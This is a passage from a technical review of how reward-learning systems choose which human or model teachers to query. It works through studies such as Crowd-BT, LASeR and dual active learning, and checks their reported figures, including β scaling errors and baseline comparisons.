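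The restaurant simulation comes closer to a fair test because it included both weighted uniform querying and a policy that always asked the most reliable teacher. But nearly all its teachers were accurate on typical pairs, so it tested whether a system should seek out noisier teachers and did not test whether a system can avoid useless ones.

Researchers studying query selection have compared a wider range of rules. *Active Reward Modeling* chooses which comparisons people should label using Fisher information, applied to the last layer of a neural reward model. It reports that this method outperformed other selection methods from deep learning and classical statistics on several open-source language models and datasets. A similar experiment could compare ways to choose teachers, but the paper tests only ways to choose comparisons.

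### Vaccine tests as teachers

In the other task, the teachers are medical tests. A simulated trial has three arms: Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine. At each step, the system either treats a participant or runs a test. A treated participant shows no symptoms, a cough or a fever, and a test compares two of these outcomes. The system can see the symptoms but doesn't know their utilities, which Freedman and colleagues set at 8 for no symptoms, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. Vaccine A leaves 90% of participants without symptoms and has an average utility of 7.5, compared with 5.75 for Vaccine B and 5 for no vaccine.

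They ran every method 25 times for 1,000 steps on this single problem. The system's grid of possible utilities and outcome probabilities was finer than in the conference task, with five times as many states, which made planning harder.

ATS used Vaccine A more often as the trial went on. The policy that picked arms at random and never tested earned slightly more reward, but it never learned which vaccine was best. The naive methods identified the best vaccine but ran more tests than they needed. The 2023 preprint by Freedman and colleagues nevertheless lists the naive method with T = 50 among those that performed well.

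Freedman and colleagues conclude that only ATS met both goals of the trial, identifying the best vaccine and limiting infections along the way. The hidden utility bandit has a single objective, to maximize the discounted sum of utilities, and on that measure ATS scored lower than a policy that learns nothing. If finding the best vaccine matters beyond the trial, the model should include a reward for it. A discount factor closer to 1 would partly do this, since ATS's advantage comes late.

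They suggest that the random policy did well because it avoided expensive tests, but the fees they list are too small to explain much. They say they multiplied prices of $1.20 for a symptom survey, $42 for an antigen test and $62 for an RT-PCR test by 0.05, which would give fees of 0.06, 2.1 and 3.1. The listed fees are 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31, which correspond to a factor of 0.005. At those values, even the most expensive test costs far less than the treatment it displaces, which is worth about 6 units on average.

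The loss of a treatment each time ATS runs a test comes mostly from the model, since researchers in a vaccine trial can test one participant and vaccinate another on the same day. Even with this loss, ATS could have done better. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking arms at random gives a discounted return of about 608 over an unlimited future, and using Vaccine A from the start gives 750. A system could run about 20 RT-PCR tests at the listed fee, treat nobody in the meantime, and still match the random policy if it then used Vaccine A every time. With the fee at 3.1, it could run about 14. If the tests were error-free, an average of 4.5 random comparisons would reveal the order of the three outcomes. ATS therefore either tested far more than it had to or took a long time to act on what it had learned.

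The β values also have a scaling problem. Freedman and colleagues derived them from each test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects. They treat sensitivity as the probability that the test ranks a healthy patient above an infected one.

| Test | Listed β | Accuracy at a gap of 1 | Accuracy at a gap of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | 59% | 94% |
| Antigen | 1.32 | 79% | 99.995% |
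| RT-PCR | 2.54 | 93% | Almost 100% |

The figures for a gap of 1 look like plausible sensitivities, but the gap between no symptoms and a fever is 7.5 on the paper's utility scale. To give the same sensitivities at that gap, the β values would have to be 7.5 times smaller, or about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.34. If the simulation used the listed β values with the listed utilities, its $1.20 survey was slightly more accurate at telling these two outcomes apart than a real RT-PCR test. The choice between a cheap test and an accurate one, which the case was supposed to illustrate, would then be much easier than in reality.

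The tests also give the system little useful information in this case. Vaccine A leaves the most participants without symptoms and the fewest with a fever, so it is the best choice under any utilities that rank no symptoms above a cough and a cough above a fever. If the trial designer gave the system this ranking at the start, it could find the best vaccine by observing participants' symptoms, without using the tests.

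## Finding out how reliable each teacher is

The selection rules of Barnett and colleagues and of Freedman and colleagues use a known β for each teacher. In practice, developers usually have to estimate β from answers that nobody has marked as right or wrong.

### What answers reveal about β

Because β and Δ enter the choice formula only as a product, we can't separate them using one teacher's answers, however many pairs that teacher compares. A teacher who prefers A to B 73% of the time could have β = 1 and Δ = 1, or β = 0.1 and Δ = 10.

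The logarithm of a teacher's odds of being right equals βΔ, so when two teachers compare the same pair, dividing one's log odds by the other's cancels the gap Δ and leaves the ratio of their βs. If one teacher picks the better item 60% of the time and another 90%, their log odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the second teacher's β is about 5.4 times the first's. This ratio is enough for most purposes, because the system can set one β to 1, which only fixes the unit of utility. The true scale matters when the system has to weigh utility against a teacher's fee.

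Estimates of the ratio are very uncertain at first. After 30 answers each, these two teachers would typically have 18 and 27 right. Someone guessing would get at least 18 right about 18% of the time, so the weaker teacher's β could be zero and the ratio infinite. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio starts at 1.5 and has no upper limit. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the ratio would take about 700 answers from each teacher, or about 290 on a pair of options with twice the gap in value. A much wider gap would not help, because the better teacher would then almost never make a mistake.

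The calculation also assumes that the system knows which item is better. Without that knowledge, the system cannot tell the correct order from its reverse using the answers alone, because reversing every pair and flipping the sign of every β leaves all the probabilities the same. A negative β describes a teacher who usually picks the worse item, perhaps after misreading the instructions. The system can rule out the reversed order only with an outside assumption, such as that most teachers do better than guessing.

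Freedman and colleagues prove that answers about a shared pair determine every teacher's β up to a common factor. They simulated two teachers, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 1. After running a random policy for 1,000 steps, they estimated both values and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. They describe the estimates as accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 simulations.

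This error is large for a true value of 0.01. Rescaling makes the better teacher's estimate exactly right whenever the system ranks the two correctly, so nearly all the error falls on the weaker teacher. The typical error in that teacher's β is about 0.25, or about 0.35 if the published figure is an average over both teachers, which is 25 to 35 times the true value. Setting the weaker teacher's β to zero without asking any questions would have given a squared error of 0.0001. Sampling noise could explain the result, since about 64 answers on a pair with a gap of 1 would produce a typical error of 0.25.

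The estimates are still good enough to tell a useful teacher from one who is almost guessing, but too inaccurate for interpreting the weaker teacher's answers. At a gap of 3, that teacher is right barely more than half the time, but a system that had estimated β at 0.25 would expect 68% accuracy.

The missing scale is also easy to overlook. Leaving out the final division by the gap would explain why the β values in Freedman and colleagues' vaccine study are 7.5 times too large.

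They also mention making β part of the hidden state, so that the planner learns it while acting, but they warn that this makes planning harder. With ten possible values of β for each of three teachers, the number of states would grow a thousandfold.

### Teachers as bandit arms

A system can learn how reliable its teachers are while asking the questions it already needs to ask. Bandit algorithms provide rules for doing this, with each teacher as an arm and a correct answer as the reward.

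An upper confidence bound rule scores each teacher by their share of correct answers plus a bonus for having rarely been asked, then asks the teacher with the highest score. ATS's planner chooses simulated moves in much the same way. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each teacher's accuracy, draws one value from each distribution, and asks the teacher with the highest draw.

Suppose Ann has answered 14 of 20 questions correctly and Ben 2 of 4. A common bonus is √(2 ln N/n), where N is the total number of answers from all teachers and n is the number from the teacher being scored. Adding it to each teacher's observed accuracy gives 0.70 + 0.56 = 1.26 for Ann and 0.50 + 1.26 = 1.76 for Ben, so the rule selects Ben, who has answered fewer questions. Thompson sampling would select Ben about 21% of the time if every accuracy were assumed equally likely at the start.

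With this payoff, both rules gradually settle on the most accurate teacher. That teacher isn't always the most informative, so the bandit can choose a less informative teacher even with perfect estimates of everyone's accuracy.

The standard rules also assume that a teacher's accuracy stays the same. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated annotators whose accuracy varied with mood and fatigue. Selecting annotators based on mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy reduced annotation errors. These effects were built into the simulation, so it can't show how large they are in real annotators.

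A more basic difficulty is that the system never observes the payoff. It can count Ann's 14 correct answers only if it has the right answers to compare hers with.

### Estimating teachers and items together

One solution is to estimate the teachers' reliability and the items' worth from the same answers. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, do this with a model called Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley-Terry. Each teacher has a quality η, and the probability that the teacher prefers item i to item j is

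ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability for the pair, with β fixed at 1. A teacher with η = 1 follows Bradley-Terry, one with η = 0.5 guesses at random, and one with η = 0 gives the opposite of every Bradley-Terry answer. The model discards answers from a teacher with η = 0.5 and reverses those from a teacher with η = 0.

Quality in this sense differs from β. A teacher with η = 0.8 picks the worse item about 20% of the time even when the gap is very large, whereas a teacher with a positive β hardly ever does. η is therefore easier to separate from the gaps, because a teacher's error rate on the easiest pairs reveals it. But the model uses a single β for all teachers, so it can't describe one who is excellent on easy pairs and poor on close ones.

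The fitting procedure estimates the items' scores while holding the teachers' qualities fixed, then estimates the qualities while holding the scores fixed, and repeats. Chen and colleagues compared two ways to set the initial qualities. One was to trust every teacher completely, and the other was to use each teacher's results on five test questions.

In the simulation, 100 teachers judged 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, and each pair received ten answers. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method's final ranking put in the right order.

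| Average accuracy of teachers | Bradley-Terry, all teachers alike | Crowd-BT, starting from full trust | Crowd-BT, starting from five test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 83% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 17% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most teachers were worse than guessing, Crowd-BT with full trust produced a largely reversed ranking. The ranking was 10.9% right in the 33% pool, so reversing it would have made it 89.1% right, about the same as the version with test questions. Five test questions are a poor measure of any one teacher, since a teacher who is right 70% of the time gets fewer than three of the five right 16% of the time. Across 100 teachers, however, five questions each were enough to show whether the ranking needed reversing. The test questions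 made no practical difference in pools whose average accuracy was 50% or more.

Teachers don't all have to judge the same pairs, either. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues divided 4,000 answers in different ways among teachers who averaged 67% accuracy. With 20 answers on each of 200 pairs, the correlation between estimated and true quality was 0.97, and Crowd-BT put 80% of pairs in the right order. With one answer on each of 4,000 pairs, the correlation was still 0.95, and Crowd-BT put 95% of pairs in the right order. No two teachers answered the same question in that case, but their answers were still linked because each item appeared in many comparisons.

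Crowd-BT can also choose the next pair and teacher together. For every combination, it calculates how much an answer should change its estimates of the two items, adds γ times the expected change in its estimate of the teacher's reliability, and picks the combination with the highest total. A larger γ gives more weight to learning about teachers. With 100 items and 100 teachers, it has 495,000 combinations to compare before each question.

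The update formula shows why γ matters. Suppose the system estimates a teacher's quality at 67%, based on very little evidence, and asks the teacher to compare two items whose order is already 95% certain. If the teacher agrees with the expected order, the estimate rises to 74%. If the teacher disagrees, it falls to 52%. But if either item is equally likely to be better, the estimate stays at 67% whatever the teacher answers. The best questions for testing teachers are therefore those that reveal the least about the order of the items.

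In a simulation that started with too much trust in the teachers, the system learned quickly at first with γ = 0, but its accuracy later fell as it kept sending pairs to bad teachers. With γ = 30, it learned slowly at first because it used its first few hundred questions mainly to find out how reliable the teachers were. With teachers who were 67% accurate, average accuracy over the course of learning was 73% for γ = 0, 77% for γ = 5 and 78% for γ = 20.

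The gains were smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues had 624 annotators judge which of two texts was harder to read, collecting 12,728 comparisons among 491 documents. At each method's best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry and 68.6% for a model with a separate noise level for each annotator, which works much like a separate β. About half of the annotators appeared perfect by the model's estimates, which left little for it to correct.

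Chen and colleagues also report that active selection reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost. But a random ranking is right half the time, so if the best accuracy was 69.8%, active selection reached 63%, only about two-thirds of the way from chance to the best. A later method, in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017), improved on Crowd-BT's rankings by roughly 5% on a standard measure of rank agreement and ran 33 times faster on a set of video quality judgements.

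### Substitutes for a known right answer

Test questions are the most direct way to measure a teacher, but they have to be the right difficulty. The information an answer gives about β is Δ²p(1 − p), which has the same form as the formula for information about the gap and also peaks when βΔ is about 2.4. The ideal test question therefore has a gap of 2.4 for a teacher with β = 1 and 0.6 for one with β = 4. On a pair with a gap of 5, both teachers are right more than 99% of the time, so the question does little to distinguish them. Even with ideal questions and known gaps, estimating β with a standard error of 20% takes about 57 answers.

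When no experts are available to write test questions, Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs that more than ten annotators have judged with at least 90% agreement. These pairs tend to be easy, because teachers with β = 1 agree that often only when the gap is about 2.2 or more. If most annotators share a misconception, the answer key will include it.

How often teachers agree can show how accurate they are, without an answer key, as long as there are at least three of them and their mistakes are independent. Suppose each teacher has a fixed accuracy, and let q be twice that accuracy minus one. For any two teachers, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their q values. If the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%, the products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The first teacher's q² is 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so q is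 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second teacher and 60% for the third.

When teachers share mistakes, the calculation can rank a less accurate teacher above a more accurate one. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two workers are each right 70% of the time. If the workers erred independently, they would agree on 58% of pairs. If they instead agree on 80% because both tend to miss the same plausible errors, the calculation would estimate the workers' accuracy at 89% and the expert's at 71%. A system that relied on these estimates would stop asking the expert, who was the only person who could have exposed the mistake.

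Disagreement can also reflect legitimate differences in judgement. Gruber and colleagues point out that the usual way of separating these from errors is partly circular, because people infer from disagreement that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate.

Raw agreement also understates the reliability of teachers who get the hard questions. An expert with β = 2 is right 65% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.3, while a worker with β = 0.5 is right 82% of the time on pairs with a gap of 3. If the system sends close pairs to the expert, as it should, the expert will look worse than the worker. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) addresses this by modelling the difficulty of each task along with the skill of each worker. Its method assigns the most reliable workers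 to the tasks with the highest risk of a wrong label, and it improved accuracy on facial images labelled by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

The system can also judge teachers by how well their answers agree with its current model, as Crowd-BT does when it updates its estimate of a teacher's quality. This risks a feedback loop, in which the first teachers shape the model and the system then treats anyone who contradicts them as less reliable.

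*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reward models instead of people. The paper uses four reward models to train a language model, Llama-3-8B. For each batch of 16 prompts, an upper confidence bound rule picks one reward model, taking the content of the prompts into account. The language model writes 30 answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the resulting pairs. The rule's feedback on its choice is the negative of the training loss, which is high when the language model, after training on the batch, clearly favours the answers that the reward model ranked higher.

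Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss indicates consistent, informative rankings. But the loss would also be low if the language model already agreed with the rankings and learned little from them, or if the reward model followed a simple wrong rule, such as favouring longer answers. To check this, they tested the trained bandit on a benchmark with known correct preferences. The reward models it picked agreed with those preferences more often than any single reward model did. In this pool, then, low loss was associated with more accurate rankings, though the researchers had picked all four reward models for their strong results on a leaderboard.

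The method averaged 76.3% accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Picking a reward model at random gave 74.7%, using the best single reward model gave 75.1%, and training on the pairs where the four reward models agreed most gave 75.4%. The lead is small but looks stable, since the standard deviation over five runs was below 0.3 points on each benchmark. A bandit that ignored the prompts performed comparably, so most of the gain apparently came from learning which reward models were better overall.

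### What a wrong β does

Overestimating a teacher's reliability is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the system starts with equal odds that either of two items is better by 1, asks the same teacher repeatedly, and stops when it is 95% sure. The figures below are calculated from the choice formula.

| True β | Assumed β | Lead at which the system stops | Average number of questions | How often it is right |
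|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 answers | 22 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 answers | 4 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 answers | 2.5 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 answers | 8 | Almost 100% |

Underestimating the good teacher triples the number of questions but does no other harm. Overestimating the poor teacher makes the system stop after about four questions, with 98% confidence in a conclusion that is wrong more than a quarter of the time. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' proof about mistakes by teachers whose β the system has set too high.

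Choosing the teacher with the highest estimated reliability tends to mean choosing one whose reliability is overestimated, because a high estimate is often partly luck. If ten teachers are all right 70% of the time and each answers five test questions, there is an 84% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A system that took the scores at face value would send its questions to that teacher and trust the answers far too much. Starting every teacher's estimate near the pool's average, and adjusting it only as evidence accumulates, reduces the problem.

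Some errors are harmless. If the near-guesser's β in Freedman and colleagues' test is estimated at 0.25 instead of 0.01, it still takes five wrong answers from that teacher to outweigh one correct answer from the teacher with β = 1, and five guesses are all wrong only about 3% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found that reward learning is highly sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people give feedback. Their planner received the true β values in the conference task, so its results there don't show how well it would work with estimated ones.

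### When learning about teachers costs too much

Every question used to test a teacher leaves one fewer for learning about the items. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how much the teachers differ in reliability and how many questions remain.

Suppose we know that one of the system's two teachers is right 80% of the time on typical pairs, but not which one. The system can divide its questions evenly between them, or first give each five test questions and then ask only the one with the higher score. The table shows how many questions the system must ask in total, including the ten tests, before testing gives more information per answer, on average, about the order of a new pair than dividing the questions evenly.

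| Accuracy of the other teacher | Chance that the test picks the better teacher | Total questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 15 |
| 60% | 75% | 27 |
| 70% | 64% | 94 |
| 75% | 57% | 370 |

Testing teachers is soon worth the effort when it can expose one who guesses. When the teachers are nearly equal, testing often leads to choosing the wrong one, and even choosing the right one gains little. A long series of tests would identify the better teacher more reliably, but its benefits would take even longer to outweigh the effort.

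Crowd-BT's simulations follow the same pattern. Among teachers who averaged 91% accuracy, raising γ from 0 to 20 slightly lowered the ranking's average accuracy, from 84.1% to 83.4%. In the pool that averaged 83%, when the system had already used five test questions to estimate each teacher's quality, the same change lowered ranking accuracy from 86% to 79%, because the system kept using queries to learn about teachers whose quality it had already roughly estimated.

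The workload of each teacher matters as much as the size of the project. The annotators in the reading experiment gave about 20 answers each on average, with a limit of 40. Five test questions would have been a quarter of an average annotator's work. In the two-teacher example, the break-even point is about 14 answers per teacher if the other teacher's accuracy is 60%, but 47 if it is 70%. By this rough measure, testing such short-term workers would be worthwhile to catch those who guess or nearly guess, but not to rank the rest.

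Reusing what the system has learned spreads the effort of learning it over more questions. Nguyen and colleagues trained their bandit on ordinary chat prompts, then applied it to the reasoning benchmarks without further learning. Its accuracy was 76.2%, almost the same as when it learned on the benchmarks. But its teachers were reward models, and estimates of people's reliability are likely to go out of date sooner because people get tired and change jobs.

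A planner could also set how much of a fixed budget to spend on learning about teachers. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) take this approach in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, where they treat choosing pairs and workers as a sequence of decisions under a budget. They report high ranking accuracy at a lower labelling cost on simulated and real data.

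## Matching teachers to kinds of question

A system that gives each teacher a single β treats that teacher as equally reliable on every subject. Suppose a lawyer has β = 2 on questions about law and β = 0.2 on questions about medicine, and a doctor has the reverse. At a gap of 1, each picks the better answer 88% of the time in their own field and 55% of the time outside it. With one β per person, the system would rate the two as equals and gain nothing by choosing between them. If β depends on both the teacher and the subject, the system can send legal questions to the lawyer and medical questions to the doctor. Each answer then carries about twice as much information, on average, as it would if the system picked between the two at random.

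### Four simulated specialists

Daniels-Koch and Freedman make each teacher's β depend on the two items being compared. Each item is a short stretch of behaviour described by one or more features, and each teacher has a centre in this feature space. The teacher's β is 1 when both items lie at the centre and falls along a bell curve as either item moves away.

The four teachers in the experiment are programs that follow the Boltzmann formula, with centres spaced evenly over the range of behaviour. The learner is PEBBLE, an RLHF algorithm that trains the reward model and the agent at the same time. Its two tasks are balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk, each with a maximum of 1,000 points per episode.

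One version of the system asked a random teacher, and the others asked the teacher with the highest β for the question. The researchers also varied how the system chose its questions. Disagreement sampling picks comparisons on which the reward model's networks predict different rewards. The table gives the average reward in the final episodes over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Teacher | Question | Cartpole | Walker |
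|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similar items | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The improvement on the walking task is almost seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement on cartpole is only 1.7 times its standard error, and with five runs it could plausibly be due to chance.

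Daniels-Koch and Freedman define the problem so that the learner doesn't know any teacher's β and has to work out who is reliable on what. In their experiment, however, the selection rule used the true values. They acknowledge that nobody could do this with real people, so the results estimate the benefit of knowing each teacher's expertise perfectly.

### Questions outside everyone's field

Some comparisons fall outside every teacher's field because the two items come from different fields. Reliability can drop quickly in these cases. For example, suppose items have one feature, the four teachers have centres at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and β = exp(−d²), where d² is the sum of the two items' squared distances from the teacher's centre. The accuracies are for a utility gap of 3.

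| Positions of the two items | Highest β among the four | Accuracy of the best teacher | Accuracy of a random teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 95% | 64% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 75% | 63% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.14 | 60% | 53% |
| 1 and 4 | 0.007 | 51% | 50% |

Choosing the teacher well helps a lot in the first row and hardly at all in the last. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore tried showing teachers pairs of similar items, so that both were more likely to lie within one specialist's field. The system can still compare distant items indirectly, through the items between them, but the errors add up along the chain.

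Very similar items differ little in their features, so an answer about them gives little information about what makes behaviour good. To avoid such questions, Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried a hybrid rule, which selects pairs that are close together but on which the networks disagree.

The evidence for either remedy is weak. Compared with disagreement sampling, pairing similar items lowered the average on cartpole by 176 points and raised it on the walking task by 60, and the hybrid rule raised both averages by less than 50. Each difference is less than 1.5 times its standard error. The remedies might matter more in a task where behaviour from different fields often had to compete.

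### Why the highest β wins here

Part of the gain from choosing specialists may come from how the reward model learned from the answers. The training loss in the paper contains no β, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman don't say that the reward model received the β of the teacher who answered. If it didn't, training gave a specialist's answers the same weight as those of a teacher who was nearly guessing.

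A reward model that assumes β = 1 for every answer underestimates gaps wherever the answers are noisier than that. In the table above, the best teacher is right 60% of the time about items at 1 and 3. The model would fit a gap of 0.4 to this, although the true gap is 3. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would leave the best behaviour unchanged, but here the gaps between fields shrink far more than the gaps within them. Random teachers also add noise within the fields. Some of the rise from 259 to 890 could therefore disappear if the uniform version weighted each answer by its teacher's β.

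The result is consistent with the restaurant simulation, even though always asking the most reliable teacher was worse than greedy selection there. Asking a noisier teacher barely reduced accuracy in that simulation, whereas non-specialists often do little better than guessing.

The two experiments also measure different things. The restaurant simulation scored the estimated weights, while Daniels-Koch and Freedman scored the trained agent's behaviour, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards. They also compared picking the teacher with the highest β only with picking one at random. A rule that picked the most informative teacher might have done even better, particularly on pairs with gaps well above 2.4, where a teacher with β = 1 makes few mistakes.

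### Finding where each field begins and ends

A project with real teachers would have to find out what each one is expert in. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest measuring how much a teacher's answers vary across similar questions, or training a network alongside the reward model to predict expertise.

In *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2023) study a related problem in which the system eventually observes results. In their example, several doctors estimate how well each possible treatment would work for a patient. The system chooses one treatment, observes how the patient does, and gradually learns whose advice to follow for which patients.

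The method starts with a single rule for combining the doctors' advice. It then tries splitting the cases by a feature, such as whether the symptoms concern the heart, and gives each part its own rule. It keeps the split if the two rules together would have achieved a higher reward than the single rule. Because results are available only for the treatments the system chose, the method weights each result by one over the probability of that choice, so a treatment with a 25% chance of being chosen counts four times. Repeating this process produces a decision tree whose branches are fields of expertise, and the tree tends to leave out features unrelated to expertise.

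Abels and colleagues let the rule on each branch combine the advice of several experts. Combining advice can sometimes do better than the best expert for the case, which a system that follows one expert at a time can't do.

The method can't be applied directly to reward learning, where the system gets no results and would need test questions or some other substitute. Dividing questions into more kinds also leaves fewer cases of each kind from which to learn about each teacher.

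### Choosing the question and the teacher together

Liu and colleagues take the subjects as given and choose the question and the teacher at the same time, which they call dual active learning. They describe three models of teachers, each more general than the one before:

- Every teacher has the same β, fixed at 1, as in standard RLHF.
- Each teacher has one β for all subjects, as in the work of Barnett and colleagues.
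- Each teacher has a separate β for each subject.

They use the subject-specific model, which is flexible but requires 308 values of β, one for each of 14 teachers in each of 22 subjects. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mention another approach, predicting a person's β from characteristics such as their background. This lets the system apply what it learns about one person to others like them.

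As in the restaurant simulation, the system has to learn the weights in a weighted sum of features. In the language-model experiments, the features are the numbers that a pretrained model produces just before its last layer. Each answer adds the following matrix to the system's information about the weights:

β²p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

The first part is the information about the utility gap. The vector z lists the differences between the two items' features, so zzᵀ shows which weights the answer gives information about. The sum of these matrices over all the answers is the total information, H.

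A D-optimal design divides the questions among the available pairs and teachers to maximize the determinant of H. The weights that remain plausible form roughly an ellipsoid, and a larger determinant means a smaller volume. When there are two weights and each answer concerns only one of them, the determinant is the information about the first weight times the information about the second. If these are 10 and 2, the determinant is 20. An answer that adds 0.4 to the information about the first weight would raise the determinant to 20.8, while one that adds only 0.2 to the information about the second would raise it to 22. The criterion therefore favours questions about the weights about which there is least information.

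Calculating a new determinant for every combination of pair and teacher would be slow. Liu and colleagues use a standard identity to avoid it:

det(H + w × zzᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + w × zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here w is β²p(1 − p). Since det(H) is the same for every candidate, the system only has to find the candidate with the highest score, w × zᵀH⁻¹z. The first factor is the information that the teacher's answer would give about the gap, and the second is approximately the variance of the system's current estimate of the gap. With the 3,072 features of the model in the experiments, computing a determinant takes on the order of 30 billion operations, while computing a score takes about 10 million once the system has the inverse of H.

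The next table works through a choice between two pairs, using invented values.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Variance of the estimate | Teacher | Information (w) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 0.5 | Lawyer, β = 2 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Law | 3 | 0.5 | Generalist, β = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Medicine | 0.5 | 0.3 | Doctor, β = 2 | 0.786 | 0.236 |
| Medicine | 0.5 | 0.3 | Generalist, β = 0.8 | 0.154 | 0.046 |

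The system would send the medical pair to the doctor, even though its estimate of the gap is less certain for the law pair. If it had to send the law pair to someone, it would choose the generalist, because the lawyer would almost never make a mistake at a gap of 3.

After each answer, the system refits the weights by maximum likelihood and recalculates the scores. Liu and colleagues also tested a faster batch version, which takes the K highest-scoring combinations at once and refits only after all K answers. Batches suit human teachers, who can then work in parallel. But a batch can contain several nearly identical questions, because each scores highly until someone answers one of them.

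### What the guarantees assume

Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers T grows, the estimated weights become as precise as the D-optimal design allows, measured by the volume of the ellipsoid. This holds even though the ideal design depends on the true weights, which the system has to estimate while it is choosing questions.

The theorem also compares dual selection with choosing only the questions or only the teachers. The determinant under dual selection is at least as large as with either alternative, because the D-optimal design has the largest determinant by definition. A larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid, but a smaller ellipsoid can still be longer in some directions, so the error may not be smaller for every pair of items.

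The proof assumes that the teachers follow the Boltzmann formula with known β and that the weighted sum describes utility correctly. The features, weights and β values must stay within fixed limits, and the available questions must together be enough to determine every weight. The proof also assumes that the number of features stays fixed while T grows without limit.

The language-model experiments are far from that limit, since they use 5,000 answers to learn 3,072 weights. Each answer provides information in only one direction, so the determinant of H is zero until the system has at least 3,072 answers. While it is zero, every choice would look equally bad. Liu and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of H and remove it once the determinant is positive without it. The system chooses at least the first 61% of its questions with this adjusted rule.

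A further theorem bounds the utility a system loses by acting without knowing the true weights. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many answers. It applies to a cautious policy, which picks the action with the highest worst-case utility across all the weights that are still plausible. Liu and colleagues show why caution can matter with an example in which the data never include the best of four actions. The loss from simply trusting the estimated weights stayed constant as data accumulated, even though the estimates kept improving.

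In the paper's theorem, estimates from question-only and teacher-only selection also improve at the 1/√T rate, so that rate isn't an advantage of active selection. Better selection only reduces the constant that multiplies it. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of features. With 3,072 features and T = 5,000, √(3,072/5,000) is already 0.78 before multiplying by constants that may be large, so the bound isn't very informative about the language-model experiments.

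### How much each choice adds in simulation

The main simulation has five weights, 10,000 pairs, five subjects and 20 simulated teachers. Each teacher's β in each subject is a random number between 0 and 2, and the system is given all these values. Liu and colleagues compared the methods after 1,000 answers. Their main measure, generalised variance, is the determinant of the matrix describing uncertainty in the weights. With five weights, collecting n times as many answers of the same kind divides it by n⁵, which exaggerates the differences between methods. The last column therefore converts it into the number of random answers that one selected answer replaces.

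| What the system selects | Generalised variance (× 10⁻¹¹) | Average error in the weights | Random answers replaced by one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 190,035 | 3.30 | 1 |
| Teacher only | 2,571 | 2.16 | 2.4 |
| Question only | 41 | 1.48 | 5.4 |
| Question and teacher | 5.6 | 1.25 | 8.1 |

Selecting questions helped more than selecting teachers, and adding teacher selection to question selection made each answer about 50% more valuable. Liu and colleagues describe their estimator as using the β of whichever teacher answered, so random selection here is a form of uniform querying with weighted answers. The conference experiment lacked this baseline.

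The gain from selecting teachers is about as large as expected. The items in a pair differ in utility by about 0.26 on average, so even a teacher with β = 2 picks the better one only about 63% of the time. When gaps are this small, the information in an answer is close to β²/4. The average β² is 1.33 for a random teacher and 3.64 for the best of 20, so an answer from the best teacher should carry about 2.7 times as much information on average.

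Because of the same small gaps, the most informative teacher for almost every pair is the one with the highest β in the subject. The simulation therefore can't show whether a system should ever prefer a noisier teacher. Liu and colleagues argue against always choosing the most reliable teacher, but they don't compare their method with one that does. Of the five methods they do compare it with, four choose teachers at random and one chooses them by the D-optimal criterion.

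The estimates were also poor in absolute terms. A system that left all five weights at zero would have an error of 1.12, lower than that of any method in the table. Selected answers did help the system choose better actions, but the choice of action depends more on the direction of the weights than on their size.

Taking 100 combinations at a time instead of one cut the computing time for one run from 1,001 seconds to 18, with little loss of precision. The generalised variance rose from 5.6 to 9.4, which is equivalent to losing about 10% of the answers.

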